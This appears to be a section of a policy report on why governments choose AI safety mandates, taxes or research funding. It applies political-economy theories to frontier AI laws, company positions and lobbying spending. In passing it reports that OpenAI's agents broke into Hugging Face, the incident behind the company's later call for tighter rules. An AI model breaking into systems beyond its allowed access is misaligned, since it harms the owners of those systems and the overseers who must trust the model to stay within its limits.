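Passing the law may not be enough either. Kellow cites Murray Edelman, a political scientist who thought the public often gets symbolic rewards instead of real ones. On this view, once the law passes, its supporters feel reassured and stop campaigning, while the regulated companies keep lobbying over how officials will apply it. An Illinois attorney general who never sued a developer would be an example.

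### Starting gently and avoiding blame

Bruce Doern, a Canadian political scientist, worked with several colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s to rank policy instruments by how coercive they are, from exhortation through spending and regulation to public ownership. Doern claimed that governments in liberal democracies prefer to start with the least coercive instruments and move to more coercive ones only when those fail.

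For frontier AI, this means governments start with voluntary agreements, then set up testing institutes and award grants, and impose mandates later. At the extreme, a government might take over a laboratory.

But spending coerces people too, since taxpayers can't opt out. Doern's scale seems to measure how much the target of a policy feels the coercion, rather than how much coercion there is. The same sequence could also arise because voluntary agreements are quicker to arrange than statutes, so even a government with no objection to coercion might start with one. A government that had a bill ready and the votes to pass it, but still chose a voluntary agreement, would be stronger evidence for Doern's claim.

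Federal countries complicate the test. If the US federal government signs voluntary agreements and Illinois later passes a law, someone could count that as a single move from voluntary measures to coercion, which fits Doern's theory, or as a separate decision by Illinois to begin with coercion. Supporters could defend any theory by choosing how to count after seeing the results, so it is fairer to count each government separately from the start.

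Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. To avoid blame, they keep divisive issues off the agenda, pass decisions to somebody else, find scapegoats, or wait and join the popular side.

Funding a research institute suits a politician who wants to avoid blame, because it passes the hard questions to experts and puts nobody out of work. A mandate is riskier, because opponents can blame it for every start-up that closes and every data centre that moves abroad. But after a disaster, voters might blame a minister who funded a study and still let the model go on sale. Weaver's theory therefore predicts that politicians will prefer funding only while voters find lost jobs easier to picture than an AI catastrophe.

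Legislatures may also pass nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, argues that stalemate usually results when politicians spend their time attacking each other. Each party might prefer having no AI law to sharing responsibility for one. Voluntary agreements and last year's budget would then continue by default, which wouldn't show that the government preferred funding.

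### A tax that stays off the budget

Richard Posner, a legal scholar, gave a reason to expect mandates instead. In "Taxation by Regulation" (1971), he argued that governments use regulation to do what they would otherwise do with taxes and spending.

Suppose a railway's branch line loses $200,000 a year and the legislature wants to keep it open. The legislature could raise taxes to pay a subsidy. Or a regulator could order the railway to keep running the line and let it charge each of its 100,000 main-line passengers $2 more. Those passengers would then be paying a $2 tax that appears in no budget and that no legislator voted for.

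A rival with no branch line to support could offer main-line passengers a fare up to $2 lower. To preserve the arrangement, the regulator therefore has to keep rivals out. Posner thought this helped explain why regulators so often restrict entry.

The Illinois law has some of the same attractions, since developers bear its costs and may pass some of them on to customers. A legislature could go further and require developers to give university researchers free computing time, which would in effect be public research funding. Posner's theory predicts that governments will use such requirements more when money is short.

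Undercutting is less of a danger than on the railway, at least for now. The cost of an annual audit is probably small for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, so a competitor gains little by being exempt. A much more expensive mandate could push customers towards open models from developers outside the state's reach.

A government can also combine a visible tax with spending. *Taxation, Political Action, and Superfund* (Yandle 1989) describes the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The 1980 law set up a $1.6 billion fund and took 87.5 percent of the money from taxes on petroleum and 42 chemicals. Every company paid the same rate on the same chemical, however carefully it handled its waste, so the tax did little to reward good behaviour. But it raised money, and Yandle argues that revenue can overcome politicians' usual reluctance to tax pollution. Industry groups,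 including the Tobacco Institute, supported Yandle's research and presumably had a stake in tax policy. A levy on frontier AI developers that paid for a testing institute would work similarly.

### Why a company might prefer a limit to a tax

Economists have long recommended charging polluters, which was the cheapest single policy in Fischer and Newell's climate comparison. In *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, Oates and Baumol (1975) add that a charge needs little enforcement because tax authorities reliably send bills, while a direct limit works only if officials catch offenders, prosecute them and win a serious penalty. Yet governments mostly chose direct limits. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, economists who studied self-interest in politics, offered an explanation in 1975.

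Their argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 100 identical factories make a smoky product. The only way to make less smoke is to make less of the product. If *q* is one factory's output in tons and *Q* is the output of all of them together, then:

- Cost of running one factory: 50 + *q*²/2
- Price that buyers will pay per ton: 35 − *Q*/40

Average cost is lowest, at $10 a ton, when a factory makes 10 tons. Competition has pushed the price down to $10, so the owners earn only an ordinary return on their money, which economists call zero profit. The government wants to cut total output from 1,000 tons to 800.

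The government charges a tax of $5 a ton. At first all the factories stay open, cut their output a little and lose about $13 each. Eventually 20 of them close. The other 80 go back to making 10 tons each, the price settles at $15, and profit returns to zero.

The government instead limits each factory to 8 tons. The price rises to $15 as before, but the average cost rises only to $10.25. Each factory makes a profit of $4.75 a ton, or $38 in total.

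**Keeping out newcomers.** Those profits attract new factories. If each new factory is also allowed to make 8 tons, more will keep opening until the price falls to $10.25. By then about 124 factories will be making 990 tons, and nearly all the smoke will have returned. The government therefore has a good environmental reason to refuse newcomers, and when it does, the profits become permanent.

| | No policy | Tax of $5 a ton | Limit of 8 tons, no newcomers |
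|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Total output | 1,000 tons | 800 tons | 800 tons |
| Price per ton | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| Total cost of production | $10,000 | $8,000 | $8,200 |
| Profit per factory | None | None, after early losses | $38 |
| Government revenue | None | $4,000 | None |

Customers pay $15 either way. The extra money goes to the government under the tax and mostly to the factories under the limit, which also wastes $200 by running them below their best size. The owners prefer the limit to the tax, and even to no regulation. Yandle compares the result to a cartel. But a limit that is too strict, below about 1.7 tons in this example, would cause the owners losses.

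Companies can usually cut pollution in other ways, such as by buying cleaner equipment. Keohane and colleagues report that in that case direct controls can raise profits only under certain conditions. The evidence is mixed. One study found that cotton producers' share prices rose when the government announced limits on cotton dust, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite.

### What the critics dispute

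Gary Yohe, an economist who published a comment on the article, argued that Buchanan and Tullock had compared a tax with a limit that wasn't equivalent to it, and that the companies gained from the difference. If the two policies were equivalent, economists would have no reason to prefer the tax and companies would have no reason to prefer the limit.

In the factory example, suppose the government auctions permits for 800 tons instead of giving each factory 8 tons for free. Factories would bid up to $5 for each permit, 20 factories would close, and the government would collect $4,000, as with the tax. So companies seem to prefer limits only because the permits are free. This may not weaken the political argument much, because governments often do give permits away. Keohane and colleagues found that American schemes for trading pollution permits had nearly always given them free to existing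 polluters.

Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, dispute the part of the article about consumers who harm each other, but not the part about factories. Suppose two households each burn 10 bundles of firewood in a winter, and each is harmed by the other's smoke. One also has central heating and can cut back easily, but the other has only its stove. They could tax firewood at $6 a bundle and share the revenue equally, or limit themselves to 6 bundles each.

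Suppose the tax leads the household with central heating to burn 4 bundles and the household with the stove to burn 8, so the total is 12 under either policy. With straight-line demand, and before counting the benefit of cleaner air, the tax leaves the first household $6 worse off and the second $18 worse off after their refunds. Equal limits leave them $8 and $24 worse off. Both should vote for the tax, whereas Buchanan and Tullock thought a household like the one with the stove might prefer equal limits.

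Main and Baird's result depends on the refund. If the households expect the government to waste some of the money, the tax becomes less attractive. In this example, both households prefer equal limits once they value each dollar of refund at less than about 83 cents. Main and Baird think this is the real reason people choose equal limits. AI developers could reason similarly about a levy, and might object less if it paid for tests they wanted.

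Frontier AI differs from the factories in Buchanan and Tullock's case. There are only a few developers, they differ widely, and the laws in Illinois, California and New York don't limit how much AI they may sell. Those laws also reserve their heavier duties for companies with large revenues, so they do little to keep newcomers out. A cap on large training runs, with free quotas for the companies that already do them, would be much closer to Buchanan and Tullock's case.

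The theory is probably more useful for predicting what developers will oppose. A standard makes a developer pay for precautions, while a tax on risk or full liability for accidents also makes it pay for the risk that remains. The theory therefore predicts that developers will fight taxes and liability harder than audits. They may also disagree about particular rules, since some rules raise a rival's costs more than their own.

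### A market for political support

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that companies would get the policy they wanted. Keohane and colleagues also consider the legislators who have to enact it. They published a later version of their paper as *The Choice of Regulatory Instruments in Environmental Policy* (1998).

In their model, interest groups offer legislators votes, donations, endorsements and other help with re-election in return for supporting particular policy instruments. Legislators can give this support in ways such as voting, holding hearings, drafting amendments and persuading colleagues. A committee chair can usually provide it with less effort than a new member.

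A legislator's price for backing a policy has three parts: the effort involved, the discomfort of acting against her beliefs, and the votes she might lose at home. The last two can be negative if she or her voters like the policy. Suppose backing an audit bill would take effort worth $30,000 to a senator and annoy voters whose support is worth $50,000, but she believes in the bill enough that backing it is worth $60,000 to her. Campaign help worth a little over $20,000 would win her over.

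Support for each instrument settles at the level where what the groups will pay equals what legislators ask. The option with the most support generally wins, and doing nothing is always one of the options.

A legislature's own views can matter more than money in this market. It may be so committed to a policy that it gives more support than any group asks for, or so hostile that no group can afford to buy its support. A rich campaign for AI safety might fail in a legislature that dislikes regulation on principle, and rich developers might fail to stop regulation in a legislature that believes in it.

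The supply side also helps explain why legislators prefer mandates to taxes. Companies pass the cost of a mandate on in their prices, where voters may not notice it. Legislators can announce a strict standard and then add exemptions or provide little money for enforcement. Many are lawyers and find rules more familiar than economic incentives. Legislators also save effort by choosing a policy that their colleagues already accept. Oates and Baumol point out that a slightly worse policy may be the better choice, even on economic grounds, if the best one would need a long and expensive campaign.

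The model has to be extended somewhat to cover research funding. Keohane and colleagues compare different ways of reaching the same level of protection and leave aside how governments choose that level, but a research grant and a safety mandate rarely aim at the same level. Funding shares one political advantage with mandates. A new laboratory and a strict law are both easy to see, while the laboratory's cost is spread thinly and the law's is hidden in prices. Governments are therefore likely to prefer either one to a tax, but visibility alone doesn't determine which of the two they will choose.

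Keohane and colleagues admit that these explanations were mostly untested when they wrote. They also cite evidence that legislators with a paper mill in their district voted against water pollution controls whether the mill stood to gain or lose relative to its competitors. If legislators respond merely to the presence of a mill, theories that rely on subtle calculations of profit may assume too much sophistication.

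### Gratitude against scarcity

The theories conflict most directly over public spending. Lowi and Wilson imply that spending is politically easy because its recipients are grateful and hardly anyone notices the cost. A university that wins a grant will thank its local legislator, but the people an audit protects will probably never know it protected them. Posner's argument implies that spending is hard because it has to appear in a budget, so legislators prefer to make companies pay through regulation.

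Both can be true in different conditions. A growing budget can fund a new research programme without cutting others, but when the budget is fixed, every dollar for AI testing comes from another programme whose recipients are also grateful and organised. CAISI's $10 million a year is much too small for taxpayers to notice, but a committee dividing a fixed sum may notice it.

Members of the U.S. Congress can win thanks by authorizing a generous sum for research, then leave the appropriators to decide which programs go unfunded. If both the desire for thanks and the shortage of money influence Congress, it can be expected to authorize more for AI safety research than it appropriates.

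### Five predictions

1. **Each government will try voluntary agreements or public funding before it passes a mandate.** This follows from Doern, and from Weaver as long as voters worry more about the costs of regulation than about AI disasters. Several governments that began by imposing binding duties on frontier developers would count against it.

2. **Research funding will attract broader support than mandates, especially when many districts share the money.** Lowi and Wilson both point this way. Research bills that divided legislators as sharply as safety mandates would count against it, and so would a central testing institute that won money more easily than widely spread grants.

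3. **Governments with tight budgets will make developers pay.** Posner's theory implies more mandates and fees where money is short, and in Congress, authorizations that exceed appropriations. The contrary evidence would be governments that cut other programmes, fund AI safety in full from general taxation and require nothing of developers.

4. **Developers will resist taxes and liability more strongly than standards and audits.** This is Buchanan and Tullock's argument without its assumption of identical factories. It would be in trouble if large developers lobbied for a tax on risk, or for full liability, in order to avoid an audit requirement.

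5. **Mandates that pass will sound stricter than they are.** Edelman expected this, and Keohane and colleagues explain why legislators find it convenient. The observation to look for on the other side is a frontier AI law with well-funded enforcement, penalties that exceed the cost of complying, and officials who impose them.

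## Which instruments do AI companies want, and why do they disagree?

AI companies mostly welcome public money for research and testing, but they disagree about mandates. Developers of the largest models, start-up investors and chipmakers earn money in different ways, so a rule that costs one company millions may cost another nothing or even bring it customers.

### Five kinds of company

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. They bear the direct cost of mandates on frontier AI, but they can comply with most of what legislators propose because they can monitor how customers use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

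Open-weight developers such as Mistral publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. These developers usually can't monitor its users or recall it, and anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards, often cheaply. A mandate to control models after release could therefore amount to a ban on open weights.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in many young companies, which it calls "Little Tech". Chip makers and cloud companies, such as Nvidia and Amazon, gain when more companies train and run models, whoever made them. Other firms build on somebody else's model, such as Harvey, which adapts OpenAI's models into an assistant for lawyers. These firms want the underlying model to be cheap and reliable, and would presumably like its developer to take responsibility for the dangers.

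The table shows what each group could expect from four policies. Some companies belong in several rows. Google, for instance, trains frontier models, publishes smaller open ones, designs chips and sells cloud computing.

| Group | Mandate on frontier developers | $500 million revenue threshold | Public testing institute | Public research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Direct costs, but rivals must take the same precautions | No relief for the largest | Free expert testing, in return for sharing unreleased models | Free results, but more competition for staff |
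| Open-weight developers | Could be impossible to meet if it requires control after release | Relief for small developers only | Evidence about risks, which may come too late to recall a model | Cheaper computing and shared data |
| Investors in start-ups | Little direct cost, but fewer open models to build on | Spares most of their companies | Useful if it replaces state rules, harmful if big developers write its tests | Computing and discoveries their companies can use |
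| Chip and cloud companies | Fewer sales if training slows down | Small customers keep buying | Little cost, and perhaps another customer | More sales |
| Firms that build on others' models | Perhaps higher prices, but a safer product to build on | Spares most of them | Free information about which model to buy | Cheaper adaptation of models |

Public spending, in the last column, has hardly any losers, which helps explain why companies with little else in common can agree on it. An industry coalition published Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July 2026, and it now has more than 200 signatories, including Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and a16z. The signatories want the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They admit that nobody can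 easily trace or reverse changes to a model once its weights are public, but think openness lets more people find and fix its flaws.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although both mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter also defends distillation, the use of one model's outputs to help train another. In June, Anthropic had proposed that developers report unauthorised distillation of their models to the government. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to want such reporting, since distillation can help a competitor copy its work.

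### How a company can profit from a rule

A company may support a mandate because it wants to prevent a disaster, or because the mandate would make it money. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of the second motive in 1971, arguing that regulation often serves the regulated industry because its companies have more reason than voters to organise. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that this process, called regulatory capture, needn't involve corruption. Regulators may rely on companies for expertise, hire from them, or let them decide which problems to discuss.

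Research funding is also open to capture. A testing institute that depends on developers for access may avoid embarrassing them, and companies may steer grants towards work that improves their products. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. By that definition, successful lobbying for a good law isn't capture.

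In the 1980s, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then have to charge more, produce less or leave the market, and the company can raise its own prices or take their customers.

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for staff, reports and an audit.

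| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost of the law as a share of revenue | Same share with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $40 million | 25% | None |
| Growing company | $400 million | 2.5% | None |
| Company just over the threshold | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Suppose the law drives ten of these start-ups out of business, and the giant picks up a tenth of their combined $400 million in revenue. If half of that $40 million is profit, the giant gains $20 million and pays $10 million to comply. The $10 million net gain gives it a reason to lobby for the law even if it cares nothing about safety.

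With a $500 million revenue threshold, the start-ups don't have to pay, so they stay in business. The giant still spends $10 million but gains no customers, so it would now oppose the law if it were entirely selfish. A revenue threshold therefore removes much of a large company's motive to support regulation as a way to exclude small competitors.

The cost of entering the market further weakens the exclusion argument. A newcomer that needs $1 billion a year for research won't be put off by another $10 million. Compliance costs are more likely to exclude mid-sized companies, but the revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois mostly exempt them.

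A threshold doesn't remove every strategic motive. The same rule may cost two large developers different amounts if one already has the monitoring system the rule requires. The choice of measure also matters. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes to cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the level in the three state laws. The framework would apply only to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test makes sense for safety, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. It would also cover a well-funded newcomer that a revenue test alone would miss.

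It is also hard to explain why a16z has criticised New York's RAISE Act as burdensome, since most start-ups fall far below the final law's threshold. The small chance of crossing the threshold later is a weak reason to object, because a start-up with a one-in-twenty chance of doing so would face an expected cost of $500,000 a year in the example, and would pay only once it was rich.

A stronger reason is that start-ups often build on open models from much larger companies. If a mandate persuaded those companies to stop publishing their weights, the start-ups would lose a cheap supply of models even though they didn't have to comply with the law themselves. Investors may also doubt that legislators will keep the threshold where it is.

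Rules can also exclude competitors without naming them. In the 2026 conversation *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune and Perault discuss proposals to have the ten or so biggest developers draft safety benchmarks for a regulator to approve. McCune, who works for a16z, fears that these developers would write tests no start-up could pass. Public funding could help, because the biggest developers would have less control over the tests if a government institute wrote them.

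### Why subsidies for computing are popular

A company that builds on another company's model has different interests from the developer. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a market in which two competing companies adapt one developer's AI model. Each company prepares its own data, pays the developer to train the model further on that data, and pays again each time its customers use the result.

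If the government subsidises the computing for this extra training, the developer, both companies and their customers can all gain. In the model, the subsidy helps consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap, so it may become more useful as computing costs fall. Beijing's city government has similarly committed 100 million yuan a year towards computing for companies that offer services based on large models.

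In the economic model, consumers always benefit from policies that make companies compete harder on quality, such as rules against exaggerating what their AI products can do. These policies also raise the AI developer's profits but lower those of the companies that use its AI model, presumably because those companies have to buy more training to keep up. Policies that encourage price competition have more varied effects and can benefit everybody.

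Qian and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to adopt policies that benefit all sides. This suggests that a computing subsidy would win wider support from industry than rules on quality, although the researchers calculated profits and didn't ask companies what they would support.

Their result also concerns consumer welfare, not catastrophic risk. A subsidy that makes an AI legal assistant cheaper and more accurate benefits lawyers and their clients, but it doesn't protect strangers from a cyberattack, whereas a subsidy for adopting a safeguard might. A government that looks for the policy with the most industry support could easily end up subsidising computing without improving safety much.

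### The case against a central regulator

Some people want binding oversight of frontier AI but distrust government regulators. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues from public choice, a branch of economics that treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own incentives. This approach focuses on what a regulator is likely to do, which may differ from what its founders intend.

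Ball accepts that AI companies might capture a regulator, especially as they know much more about the technology than its staff would, but he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and the media. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice from an AI system. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that a technical agency would let them avoid doing so.

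He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had support from both parties, but Congress didn't give it enough money or modern computer systems. Government agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and developers may not want to share commercial secrets with an agency that could use them in a prosecution.

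Ball would instead let the government license several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This reward is valuable if developers fear liability more than audits, as Buchanan and Tullock's argument implies.

Ball wrote the paper before he worked for any frontier developer. He joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new policy team, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026).

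The most obvious problem with the scheme is that developers would choose their own certifiers, so a strict certifier could lose customers to a more lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay for the damage, while a certifier may lose only its reputation. This solution works well for accidents of moderate size, but less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer.

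Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers. To do that, it would need enough expertise to recognise a bad one. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, worries that public capacity for oversight could weaken under such an arrangement. Even *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, supervises America's private regulator of stockbrokers.

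A voluntary scheme might also miss the most reckless developers, who could decide that protection from lawsuits wasn't worth the scrutiny. The scheme in *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, avoids this problem by requiring developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

The best answer to Ball's worry about lawyers and teachers is probably to give the regulator a narrow job. An agency that could act only on catastrophic risks from a handful of developers would have no power to make lawyers check legal advice. Anthropic's framework lists the violations that would allow an agency to act, and includes an option requiring the agency to go to court first. The framework would also let the government assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that developers couldn't choose their own. Narrowing the job is less of an answer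 to Ball's point about funding, though fees on developers, as in Illinois, would help.

### What the companies have asked for

**Anthropic** has supported mandates for longer than most of its competitors. On 8 September 2025, it endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI bill, which later became law, although it would have preferred federal rules (Anthropic, 2025). The following month, its chief executive replied to critics who accused the company of trying to harm start-ups. He wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. Anthropic's own revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, too high to qualify for the exemption.

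Anthropic's June 2026 framework goes considerably further than SB 53. Developers would have to hire independent evaluators, and penalties would rise with worldwide revenue. Anthropic also thinks governments should eventually be able to block or deter dangerous models, although it offers several options and suggests governments could begin with a lighter one. It would allow federal preemption of state laws only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework, and only for the specific matters that law covered.

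In its framework, Anthropic asks for public funding in addition to mandates. The money would go to independent evaluators, research on antiviral drugs, and defending water companies and hospitals against hackers. Because Anthropic asks for both, it is presumably not using research funding to avoid regulation.

**OpenAI** has changed its position more. In August 2025, it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2025). Because CAISI's agreements are voluntary, this would have made the state's mandate much easier to avoid. OpenAI also warned about the burden on start-ups: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

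By June 2026, OpenAI was more interested in building up federal oversight. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends a national framework based on the state laws, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal body for frontier safety.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 21 August, the company asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

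On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, but only for the few well-resourced developers of the most capable systems. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That is true of the company's recent position but omits the earlier lobbying.

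Lehane endorsed four more California bills, on AI assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom had signed two of them the day before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Endorsing the others could still influence the governor's decision, but a company risks much less by supporting a bill at that stage than while legislators are deciding what it should contain. Lehane admits that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of the bills before, and attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

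**Andreessen Horowitz** wants to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. In April 2025 it attacked bills that would make developers disclose information, calling them unconstitutional and "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups, as Axios (2025) reported. By December it had published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which would itself require developers of the more powerful models to disclose basic facts, such as who built the model, when they released it, what it is for and which languages it supports.

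This is a softer position on disclosure, but the rule would reveal almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Under the roadmap, a federal office would address that risk by testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. The roadmap also proposes public computing, data and research grants. Congress would lead in regulating model development, while states would keep their powers over harmful uses. Of the three, a16z comes closest to preferring public funding to mandates.

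Meta and Google signed the July letter on open weights, which commits them to little. The letter names no bill and takes no position on audits or incident reports for frontier developers. OpenAI also signed it, and within seven weeks it was asking Congress for binding safety rules.

### Sincere concern or commercial advantage?

Many people are suspicious when companies ask for regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies often help write the rules they call for and use them to protect their position. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals for California could create a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary.

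The moat theory doesn't fit SB 53 very well because of the law's revenue threshold. Kimura's argument would work only if legislators later extended the new rules to smaller companies. The rules could more plausibly give a company an advantage over other large developers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI improved its own security and monitoring, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Having already made these improvements, it would gain if its rivals had to make them too.

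But a company that sincerely cared about safety would want the same law. If careful monitoring slows a developer down, the developer may be unable to do much more of it unless its competitors are slowed too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, two companies both did better when the law required each to do more. OpenAI's request could come from greed, fear of an accident, or both, and the proposed rule would be equally useful in each case.

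Some positions are harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic says that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. This is some evidence against the prediction that developers will resist liability more than audits. However, Anthropic hasn't asked for full liability in place of audits, and none of these companies has proposed a tax on risk. Penalties that rise with revenue, and a power to block models, would also threaten Anthropic more than most companies. But it already publishes reports on the safety of its models, so a law requiring them would add relatively little to its work, and a reputation for caution probably helps it win business customers. Its boldest proposals also carry little risk for it while no legislature is close to passing them.

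State legislation makes companies' motives even harder to judge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled what the industry already did became law. Companies may have weakened the bills, or legislators may have sensibly copied practices that worked. Either way, a developer gives up little by supporting a law that mostly requires what it already does, so its support reveals little about how it would respond to a stricter one.

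The FRONTIER Act should be a better test of developers' motives. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced the bipartisan bill in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, and would replace some state rules with a national standard. A developer that mainly wants to escape state laws would support the national standard but try to weaken the audits, while one that mainly wants safer competitors would defend the audits even if the bill no longer replaced state rules.

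## What have lobbying and campaign money changed?

Several AI companies spent record sums on lobbying in 2026, and their executives and investors spent far more on elections. The effects of this spending are harder to determine than the amounts, because legislators may want the same thing as a company for their own reasons.

### How companies reach lawmakers

Much lobbying consists of giving officials information, arguments and draft text that they don't have the time or expertise to produce. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts which channels of influence mattered most in the United States. They held 17 interviews: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone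 then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence, but the interviews took place before the AI industry had a large super PAC.

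Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The experts were informed outsiders, so their opinions are better evidence of what companies try than of whether those attempts succeed.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, using 2,664 written comments from 40 federal consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study found little sign that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know, but it didn't cover private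 meetings.

Companies also have better access to officials than most people do. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order that would have increased federal oversight of AI, possibly because of what Fox News (2026) called "apparent pushback from AI leaders".

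Hiring former officials can further improve a company's access. Wei and colleagues mention a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Officials who hope for such a job might also avoid offending a future employer, although the experts disagreed about how much this mattered for AI.

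Election spending can influence legislators who aren't its targets. If a super PAC spends millions of dollars against a legislator who wrote an AI safety law, legislators elsewhere may decide not to write their own.

### Spending in Washington

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending more on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline's $7.5 million comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, but the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

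The table adds figures for larger companies from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

| Company | July–September 2025 | A quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $7.1 million (January–March) |
| Apple | $2.5 million | $3.1 million (July–September) |
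| Nvidia | Under $2 million | $2.15 million (July–September) |
| Anthropic | About $1 million at most | $2.11 million (July–September) |
| OpenAI | Under $1 million | $1.53 million (July–September) |

Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the 2025 quarter, and Google spent $3.6 million. Only part of that money concerns AI, because these companies also lobby on matters such as privacy, taxes and trade.

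The sums are small for such large companies. Even at its October 2025 revenue of about $7 billion a year, Anthropic took in $2.11 million roughly every three hours. Lobbying can therefore be worth paying for even if it rarely works. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which is more than one for every two members of Congress.

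Companies have to list the issues they lobby on, but not what they spend on each. The filings can't show how much Anthropic or OpenAI spent lobbying on mandates, or whether either spent anything lobbying on the budgets of CAISI and other research programmes. Anthropic's latest list includes children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's includes cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models and oversight of AI safety.

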